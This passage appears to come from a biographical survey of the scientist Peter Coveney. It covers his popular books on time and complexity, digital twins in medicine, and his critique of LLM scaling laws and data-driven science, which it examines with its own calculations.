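If a tenth of the gaps carry marks, this difference falls from 100 per cent to about 11 per cent in ten steps, and the colours soon become evenly mixed. Yet the rules are reversible, and after 2n steps every ball has returned to its original place and colour. On a ring with as many places as there are atoms in a spoonful of water, that return would take too long for anyone to observe. The model is also not chaotic, because an error about the colour of one ball never spreads to another.

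If the balls move anticlockwise from the same all-white start, they mix in the same way. The model's arrow of time therefore comes from its unusually orderly beginning, which raises Price's question about the early universe again. In *Cosmology, Time's Arrow, and That Old Double Standard*, Price (1994) reported that this view of the problem had become widely accepted. He also accused cosmologists of often applying a statistical argument in only one direction of time when it worked equally well in the other.

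Price had the better argument. Chaos explains why forecasts fail and why physicists need probabilities, but it cannot give time a direction if the underlying laws don't. Bricmont uses the example of a clock in a locked drawer to separate predictability from regularity. Nobody can predict the clock's state without seeing it, but it still runs regularly. In the same way, a chaotic system can follow exact laws even though nobody can predict it.

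Coveney supported the Brussels theory but also criticised it in a 1992 paper with Oliver Penrose, and Prigogine and his colleague Claude George published a rebuttal. George and Prigogine (1993) complained that the paper's title referred to the formalism in general, although its introduction said that it covered only a "small part". They also complained that the criticisms concerned a few papers about twenty years old. They said the criticisms failed even for those papers, and that they had found two major misrepresentations. The dispute was about whether the Brussels calculations were sound, which is separate from Price's argument that no calculation of this kind could produce an arrow of time.

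Relations with Price stayed civil. Coveney reviewed Price's 1996 book, *Time's Arrow and Archimedes' Point*, for *New Scientist* and, according to the publisher's quotations, called it "a useful addition to the literature on time". Prigogine called the book a significant contribution and its solution radical in *Time for an illusion* (Times Higher Education, 1996).

### Frontiers of Complexity

*Frontiers of Complexity* (1995) develops the part of the first book about order. Coveney and Highfield define complexity as the study of "the collective behavior of many basic but interacting units", which may be atoms, neurons or bits in a computer. Such units can produce patterns that none of them has alone. The book's examples range from the working of the brain to the setting of concrete, and Coveney and Highfield argue that computers made it possible to study such systems together.

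*Frontiers of Complexity* (1995) covers neural networks among several computing methods that borrow from nature. One example, explained at length, is Coveney's own cement project at Schlumberger. The Kirkus reviewer thought Coveney and Highfield "very good indeed" when they explained a model this way, but found many of their shorter summaries hard to absorb.

Another method is the genetic algorithm, which the American computer scientist John Holland invented. A program starts with many candidate solutions to a problem, keeps the best, and combines or randomly alters them to make the next generation. Coveney and Highfield warned that the method worked less well in practice than in theory. They said the programmer had to keep guiding it and usually could not trace how it reached its answer, which was a reason not to trust it with important problems.

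They were more excited by artificial life, in which researchers create creatures inside a computer and let them learn, compete or evolve. Random House's *Frontiers of Complexity* describes a school of virtual fish that learned to swim, hunt for food and scatter when a leopard shark approached. They also hoped for machines that think, and wrote that the "ultimate test of our understanding of the brain" would be to build an artificial brain with intelligence and consciousness.

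In *Mess, wonderful mess*, a review in The Independent, Zohar (1995) objected that simulating something is different from having it. A computer programmed to cackle whenever someone types a joke has no sense of humour. Zohar also argued that if simulations of a beehive and a brain look alike, researchers may have discovered only something about simulations. This doubt applies to all computer modelling, and the remedy is to compare each model with measurements of the real system. Coveney's later work on validation is largely about how to do that.

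Other reviewers disagreed about how critical Coveney and Highfield had been. In his New York Times review, *A Theory of Almost Everything*, the science writer John Horgan (1995) accused them of amplifying the field's claims, including the hope that complexity research might help to eliminate disease, war and pollution. But he called them good reporters and found "nuggets of important criticism" in the hype. One concerned self-organised criticality, the theory that many systems naturally approach a state in which a small disturbance can set off a very large change. Its standard example is a sandpile that grows until one more grain can start an avalanche. Coveney and Highfield pointed out that experiments had shown that the theory described even sandpiles poorly.

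In *Whole truths false in part* (Times Higher Education, 1995), Philip Anderson, a Nobel laureate in physics who had helped to found the study of complexity, called the book "arguably the best general book so far" on the subject. He thought it often represented the sceptical side well, but noticed that it defined complexity in several incompatible ways. He also disliked its treatment of the Brussels school. Coveney and Highfield took seriously Prigogine's principle of minimum entropy production, according to which a system held slightly out of equilibrium settles into the state that produces entropy most slowly. Anderson said real systems essentially never obey it.

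Anderson also criticised the book's treatment of spin glasses, magnetic materials in which neighbouring atoms pull each other in conflicting directions. Coveney and Highfield had given the central place to a 1975 model by David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick. Anderson, who had worked on the problem from the start, explained that the original solution was wrong, and that it mattered mainly for what physicists discovered while looking for the error. He thought more of this material would have balanced the book's emphasis on computers.

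In *Physics Today*, the physicist N. David Mermin (1996) called it "a book of lists". He said it covered the fashionable topics of the previous decade or two in sections of one to four pages, at about the level of a newspaper's science pages. On subjects he knew, he could see that it didn't give readers enough to understand them in any active way. He suggested treating the book as a guide to its 67 pages of notes and ten-page bibliography, and praised the glossary. His criticism is compatible with Anderson's praise, since a survey this broad can be accurate but too brief to teach any one subject.

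### Virtual You and the digital twin

The next joint book, *Virtual You* (2023), came nearly three decades later. It has a foreword by the Nobel laureate Venki Ramakrishnan and is about digital twins, which are computer models of patients. Coveney and Highfield want doctors to be able to try out a treatment on a patient's digital twin before giving it to the patient. They compare the resulting forecast to a weather forecast and call it a "healthcast".

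The idea of a digital twin came from engineering. During the Apollo programme, NASA used simulations of its spacecraft to work out what might fail and what to do about it. Doctors became interested in the early 2010s. A twin of a patient's circulation, for example, would need scans to give the shape of the heart and vessels, other measurements to give the blood pressure and flow, and equations for fluids and tissue to connect these quantities. Some values in the equations, such as the stiffness of an artery, are hard to measure directly, so researchers adjust them until the model reproduces what they can measure. They then run an ensemble of simulations to find out how uncertain the forecast is.

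The model also has to keep up with the patient. In the simplest method, each new measurement corrects the model's estimate:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction),

where K = σ_p²/(σ_p² + σ_m²), and σ_p and σ_m are the typical errors of the prediction and the measurement. Suppose that the model predicts a blood pressure of 130 with an error of 10, and a cuff reads 142 with an error of 5. K is then 0.8, so the estimate moves most of the way to the reading, to about 140, and its error falls to about 4.5. Under the definition in *LAFOV PET as an enabling platform for pharmacokinetics-informed digital twins*, a 2026 paper on medical scanning, a patient model without such updating is only a component or precursor of a twin.

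Most of the twins that existed when the book appeared were of that kind. *From polygenic risk to digital twins*, a 2026 article on heart disease, cites a 2022 review that found most work on cardiovascular twins consisted of simulations, which were precursors to twins updated in real time. Progress since then has been gradual. Another 2026 article, *Digital Twins as catalysts for Whole Person Health Mind Body Medicine*, describes medical twins as not yet mature enough for clinical use and still mostly limited to single organs.

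The *Financial Times* named *Virtual You* one of its best books of 2023. The reviews Highfield quotes on his website are favourable, as reviews chosen by an author usually are. The *New Scientist* reviewer warned that the concepts "come at you thick and fast" but praised the explanations. The book's subtitle, *How Building Your Digital Twin Will Revolutionize Medicine and Change Your Life*, makes a much stronger claim than the medical literature does.

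In 2025, Coveney and Highfield returned to the subject in *Digital twins and Big AI*, written with Eric Stahlberg of the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston and Mariano Vázquez of the Barcelona Supercomputing Center and the company ELEM Biotech. They reported that researchers had recently combined codes for the heart and the circulation for the first time, and called this a milestone towards a digital twin of the whole body.

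Their main proposal was to make twins faster by combining them with machine learning, an approach they call Big AI. Researchers had already trained an AI model on detailed simulations of how drugs affect the hearts of virtual people, to estimate quickly whether a new drug might disturb the heartbeat. In drug discovery, a generative model could suggest molecules and a physics-based model could calculate how well each one binds to its target. The scores would go back to the generative model to improve its next suggestions.

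In practice, predictions from physics-based models still rest partly on population averages, although Coveney and colleagues say the models' great strength is that they avoid this by using the patient's own data. A digital twin needs values that nobody can measure in a living patient, and *From polygenic risk to digital twins* suggests using AI to estimate them from population data, which brings averages into the model's inputs. Coveney's own full-body blood-flow simulation used a standard anatomical model rather than a particular patient's anatomy.

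### Books for specialists

Coveney has also written and edited technical books with other colleagues. *Computational Biomedicine* (2014), which he edited with Vanessa Díaz-Zuccarini, Peter Hunter and Marco Viceconti, is a textbook on modelling the human body. He wrote *Molecular Dynamics: Probability and Uncertainty* (2025) with Shunzhou Wan, a longstanding member of his group at UCL. In it they argue for using ensembles, as they had in their drug-binding work.

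## His case against relying on big data and language models in science

Coveney's doubts about machine learning in science go back to his own neural networks for oilfield cement, which became a commercial product. Twenty years later, in *Big data need big theory too*, Coveney, Dougherty and Highfield (2016) used the networks as a warning, arguing that they had brought nobody "one iota closer to understanding" the chemistry and so were no help in designing new materials.

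Coveney and colleagues argued that all such methods, however elaborate, fit curves to existing data. A fitted curve may be accurate between the data points but useless beyond them, and it can fail between them too if the behaviour changes abruptly. They gave the example of measuring ground height at random spots on a golf course, which would probably miss all the holes. Drug discovery has this problem because a tiny change to a molecule can greatly alter its potency.

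Researchers use theory to work out where to look. Physicists needed petabytes of collision data to find the Higgs boson, but they already had a theory that described the particle. Coveney and his co-authors wanted to redirect a substantial share of the money for gathering biological data to finding the laws of biology.

Coveney broadened his argument over the next eight years. In *Big data* (2019), Succi and Coveney still called the approach curve fitting, but said that it deserved "credit and respect, although certainly not awe". In *When we can trust computers (and when we can't)* (2021), Coveney and Highfield added that AI research was hard to reproduce. They cited a survey of 400 algorithms presented at two leading AI conferences, which found that only 6 per cent of the presenters had shared their code. In *Artificial Intelligence Must Be Made More Scientific* (2024), Coveney and Highfield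 wrote that AI often lacked "reproducibility, transparency, objectivity, and mechanistic understanding".

Coveney has adjusted his view of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. In 2021 he and Highfield said it would be a major development "if and when it is fully confirmed scientifically". Its developers shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2024. Coveney now considers it a real breakthrough, but says its predictions are hypotheses that speed up experiments without replacing them.

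### The price of a smaller error

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict and generate text. Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, tried to show with arithmetic that making LLMs bigger will never make them reliable enough for science. Sauro Succi is a physicist at the Italian Institute of Technology. They started from a scaling law,

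L = A/N^α,

where L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, and N is the amount of data, the number of parameters or the amount of computation. A is a constant. The scaling exponent α says how fast the loss falls as N grows. Jared Kaplan and colleagues had measured the exponents in 2020 as roughly 0.075 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.05 for computation.

Halving the loss takes 2^(1/α) times the resources, which is a very large increase when the exponent α is small. The table compares LLMs with two kinds of scientific computing.

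| Method | Exponent | Resources to halve the error | Resources to cut it tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical grid simulation | 2 | 1.4 times | 3.2 times |
| Averaging random samples | 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times |
| LLM, most optimistic figure | 0.1 | 1,024 times | 10 billion times |
| LLM, computation | 0.05 | about 1 million times | 10²⁰ times |

Scientists already regard an exponent of 0.5 as poor. It is also the exponent for the ensembles that Coveney uses in his drug research.

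Coveney and Succi argue that further progress in LLMs requires too many resources. Despite their title, they do not say that LLMs have hit a wall, which they define as the point at which extra resources make the results worse. LLMs had not reached that point. They illustrate a wall with a computer estimating the slope of a curve from two points a distance h apart. In single precision, bringing the points closer improves the estimate until h is about 0.001, after which rounding errors make it worse.

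However, the loss measures how well an LLM predicts the next word, not how accurate its scientific answers are. The model gives every possible next word a probability p, and the loss is the average of −ln p for the words that actually follow. Cutting the loss from 2 to 1 raises the typical probability of the right word from 14 to 37 per cent, which is a large improvement. The scaling law also doesn't predict how often the same model will solve an equation correctly. Coveney and Succi acknowledge that loss and prediction error differ, but their conclusion about scientific accuracy depends on treating them as similar.

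A model can also reason at length, use other software, or try again. Suppose it solves a certain kind of problem one time in ten, and a program can reliably identify a correct solution. If the attempts are independent, 44 of them give a 99 per cent chance of success, because 0.9⁴⁴ is about 0.01. The failure rate then falls exponentially with the number of attempts, far faster than under any scaling law in the table.

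Coveney and Succi partly anticipated this. They doubted that AI agents built from LLMs would be sustainable, but suggested that the most productive approach might be to let LLMs "hallucinate" ideas and have other parts of the system evaluate them. Their argument is therefore much stronger where checking an answer is slow or expensive.

### The reply to critics

Critics raised another objection. Nobody can predict the next word of a text perfectly, so the loss has a floor, L₀, that no amount of data will remove:

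L = L₀ + B/N^α.

Researchers who fit the measurements with a floor, a level below which the loss cannot fall, find an exponent of about ⅓ for the part of the loss above that floor, so halving that part takes only eight times the resources.

In June, Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026) replied in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* that a numerical method ought to approach the right answer as its resources grow, and that ignoring this requirement leaves "much to be desired". But they were willing to set the point aside because they thought the floor made little practical difference. However, with a data set of only a million items, a floor at 1 per cent of the starting loss is enough to slow the fall of the total loss, and real floors are higher and real data sets far larger.

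This is true of the total loss, but the critics have the stronger argument, because the total is a poor guide to what a model has learned. Suppose that the loss is 2.0 and the floor is 1.7. Eight times the data halves the 0.3 above the floor, so the total falls by only 7.5 per cent, as if the exponent were below 0.04. Yet half of the error that the model could remove is gone. If the floor exists because people choose their words unpredictably, it isn't a fault in the model.

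Succi and colleagues are more persuasive about why exponents are small. They use a theory by Utkarsh Sharma and Kaplan, in which the data depend on d independent quantities. Spacing points a distance s apart throughout a d-dimensional space takes about s⁻ᵈ points. If the quantity to predict varies smoothly, straight-line estimates between the points are wrong by about s², and the squared error is about s⁴. The loss therefore falls as

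N^(−4/d).

They put d at around 100 for modern chatbots, which gives an exponent of 0.04. They call it "quite remarkable" that LLMs compress data from thousands of dimensions to so few. Rough data make the problem worse. In the standard theory of turbulence, for example, the difference in velocity between two points grows only as the cube root of their separation, which would cut the exponent to a third of its value.

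The formula supports Coveney's older argument better than the idea of a wall. A theory that reduced a problem from 100 quantities to 10 would raise the exponent from 0.04 to 0.4, an improvement that no realistic amount of extra data could match.

### Fat tails

Coveney and Succi had offered a different explanation in 2025. A network needs nonlinear functions to learn anything complicated. These functions turn inputs that follow a bell curve into outputs that don't, and the outputs may have "fat tails", meaning extreme values are much more common than on a bell curve. Averages of such values settle slowly. Coveney and Succi suggested that the process that lets LLMs learn also makes their errors persist.

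Their numerical example contains a mistake. They take a fat-tailed distribution cut off at 100 and measure its spread in a way that gives extra weight to extreme values. They say this makes the uncertainty 100 times larger, so researchers would need 10,000 times as many samples. But they left out the fourth root in their own definition of the spread. With it, the uncertainty is about 3 times larger, and researchers would need roughly ten times as many samples.

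The link between fat tails and small exponents is still a hypothesis, and it is unclear whether the argument applies to real LLMs. These mostly use functions that suppress negative signals and pass positive ones unchanged, which Coveney and Succi say protects against long tails. They admit that the outcome depends so much on such details that a general theory can predict little.

They fear that errors will build up as developers train new models on text that earlier models wrote, a process others have named "degenerative AI". They describe this as inevitable on theoretical grounds, but call it avoidable in the heading of their conclusion. They seem to mean that it will happen if developers rely on size alone.

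### Patterns that mean nothing

Coveney often cites *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data*, a 2017 paper by Cristian Calude and Giuseppe Longo. They proved that any large enough data set, even a random one, must contain patterns.

For example, if the numbers 1, 2, 5 and 6 are coloured red and 3, 4, 7 and 8 blue, no three equally spaced numbers share a colour. If 9 is then added in red, 1, 5 and 9 match, and if it is added in blue, 7, 8 and 9 match. Every other way of colouring the numbers 1 to 9 in two colours also produces a matching trio, so the pattern comes only from the number of items.

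Coveney and Succi summarise another part of the proof, which concerns strings of n binary digits. A true pattern in a string should allow a shorter description of it. There are far fewer short descriptions than strings, so at most a fraction 2^(−κn) of all strings can shrink by a proportion κ. They take the largest realistic value of κ to be about 0.13, which gives a fraction of about 10⁻³⁹ for a string of 1,024 digits. They treat this fraction as the ratio of true correlations to spurious ones.

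But this fraction counts all possible strings, nearly all of which are noise. Real data have much more structure. Ordinary compression software, for example, shrinks English text by more than half. The calculation therefore does not show what share of the patterns a model finds in real text or measurements is false.

Patterns that arise by chance also tend to fail on fresh data. A meaningless rule may happen to predict 20 coin tosses correctly, but its chance of predicting the next 20 is about one in a million. Machine-learning researchers routinely hold back part of their data to test for this.

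Coveney and Succi reply that testing on held-back data from the same source is of "distinctly limited value". They are right, but this is a different problem. If a hospital scans its sickest patients on one machine, a program can learn to recognise the machine instead of the disease. Scans held back from the same hospital will not reveal the mistake, although scans from another hospital might. The fault comes from how the hospital collected its data, and it can occur in a small data set as easily as in a large one.

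### AI needs physics

*AI needs physics more than physics needs AI* (Coveney and Highfield, 2026) brought these arguments together in January. Succi edited the article for *Frontiers in Physics*, although it relies partly on his paper with Coveney. It calls the measurable impact of AI "modest outside a few high-profile scientific and commercial successes". As evidence, it cites drug discovery, where AI had saved several months, or up to a year in some cases, but no molecule discovered by AI had yet won full regulatory approval.

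Coveney and Highfield's most practical complaint is about missing error bars. With a physics-based simulation, researchers can find which inputs cause most of the uncertainty and measure them better. With a neural network, they might identify the parameters responsible but would not know how to change them, because the parameters do not correspond to anything measurable. A common way to estimate a network's uncertainty is to switch off some of its units and see how much the answer varies, but Coveney and Highfield say such methods typically underestimate it.

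*The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) gives some evidence that larger LLMs tend to be less uncertain and better calibrated. A well-calibrated model is right about 80 per cent of the time when it is 80 per cent confident. But calibration on one set of questions may not carry over to unfamiliar ones, where scientists most need a warning that the model may be wrong.

Coveney and Highfield also point out that a large AI model has more parameters than there are 32-bit numbers, about four billion, so many parameters must share a value. They think this makes some of them redundant. But sharing a value doesn't necessarily make parameters redundant, because they can have different effects in different parts of a network, just as the same letter can help spell different words in a book.

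Their best example is a 2025 study of planetary orbits by Keyon Vafa and colleagues. The researchers trained a model on the paths of planets and other bodies, then adapted it to new tasks in physics. The information needed to find Newton's law of gravity was in the data. Three successive positions, x₁, x₂ and x₃, separated by equal times Δt, give the acceleration:

a ≈ (x₃ − 2x₂ + x₁)/(Δt)².

Plotting acceleration against distance from the Sun would show that acceleration is inversely proportional to the square of the distance. Yet the model had learned shortcuts that worked only for particular tasks, and it did not apply Newtonian mechanics to the new ones.

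The study shows that good predictions don't prove understanding, but it doesn't rule out an AI system learning or using a physical law. An LLM trained on textbooks has descriptions of Newton's law in its training data and can write a program that applies it, though it may or may not correctly identify when the law applies.

### Big AI

The remedy that Coveney and Highfield propose is Big AI, the approach that they had already suggested for digital twins. One established method of this kind is the physics-informed neural network. Normally, training reduces only the mismatch between a network's predictions and the data. A physics-informed network has a second term in its loss:

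loss = (mismatch with data) + w × (violation of the equations).

For a fluid, the second term might measure how far the predicted flow violates conservation of mass, and the weight w sets how much that violation counts. The equations guide the network where data are scarce. Coveney and Highfield would go further and build conservation laws and symmetries into the network itself. Ideally, every parameter would correspond to a physical quantity or process.

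They set out a programme in three stages:

| Period | Main aims |
|---|---|
| 1–3 years | Better-scaling algorithms informed by physics; standard ways to check machine learning and measure its errors; shared tests against AI trained on data alone |
| 3–7 years | Quantum-inspired machine learning for industrial problems; computers that are partly analogue; reasoning about causes within physical constraints |
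| 7–15 years | Reliable quantum computers for scientific machine learning; precise general-purpose analogue computers; a theory of general intelligence grounded in physical law |

The shared tests are the most useful item because they would show where Big AI does better. Coveney and Highfield concede that it scales less well than AI trained on data alone and needs equations that researchers already understand. It may therefore struggle in fields such as economics. Coveney and Highfield favour analogue computers because they can represent continuous quantities directly and so avoid the rounding problems that Coveney found in the Bernoulli map.

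### The evidence from later in 2026

The claim of modest impact soon became outdated, at least in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by its AI agents, that the Navier–Stokes equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Coveney's blood-flow simulations are based on the same equations. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the proof's method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies.

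The proof is a clear case of AI proposing answers and another program checking them. Unreliable agents can produce a reliable result this way, whatever their scaling exponents. But the proof is about equations, and no real fluid reaches infinite speed. Coveney and Highfield distinguished mathematics from science in 2021, writing that mathematics "advances when a proof is published" but no single result can settle a question in science.

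Predictions about nature need to be tested by experiment. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) that its general-purpose models had designed proteins that showed signs of binding to five targets. Specialised biology models helped to supply sequences and choose candidates. This ability is useful to a laboratory that can test many designs, and it weakens the case that a model needs physics built in to contribute. But only the tests could show which designs worked, and binding is an early step towards a drug. Coveney's methods for measuring the reliability of predictions could help laboratories decide what to test first.

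### General intelligence, governance and risk

Coveney has long been sceptical of grand claims about machine intelligence. He and Highfield wrote in *From digital hype to analogue reality* (2020) that science neither understands intelligence nor has a reliable definition of it. In 2026, they found claims that current AI is a step towards artificial general intelligence "unconvincing". They think achieving such intelligence will require more attention to how the brain works, especially its analogue nature.

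They ask for "robust governance frameworks that ensure transparency, accountability, and safety", but do not say what rules these should contain or who should enforce them.

Coveney and Succi use alarming language about AI, including "information catastrophe" and "doom-laden scenario", to describe the build-up of errors in models and their training data. They also say they have no wish to ride a "catastrophic wave". In their paper, they take no position on whether AI could escape human control or cause human extinction.
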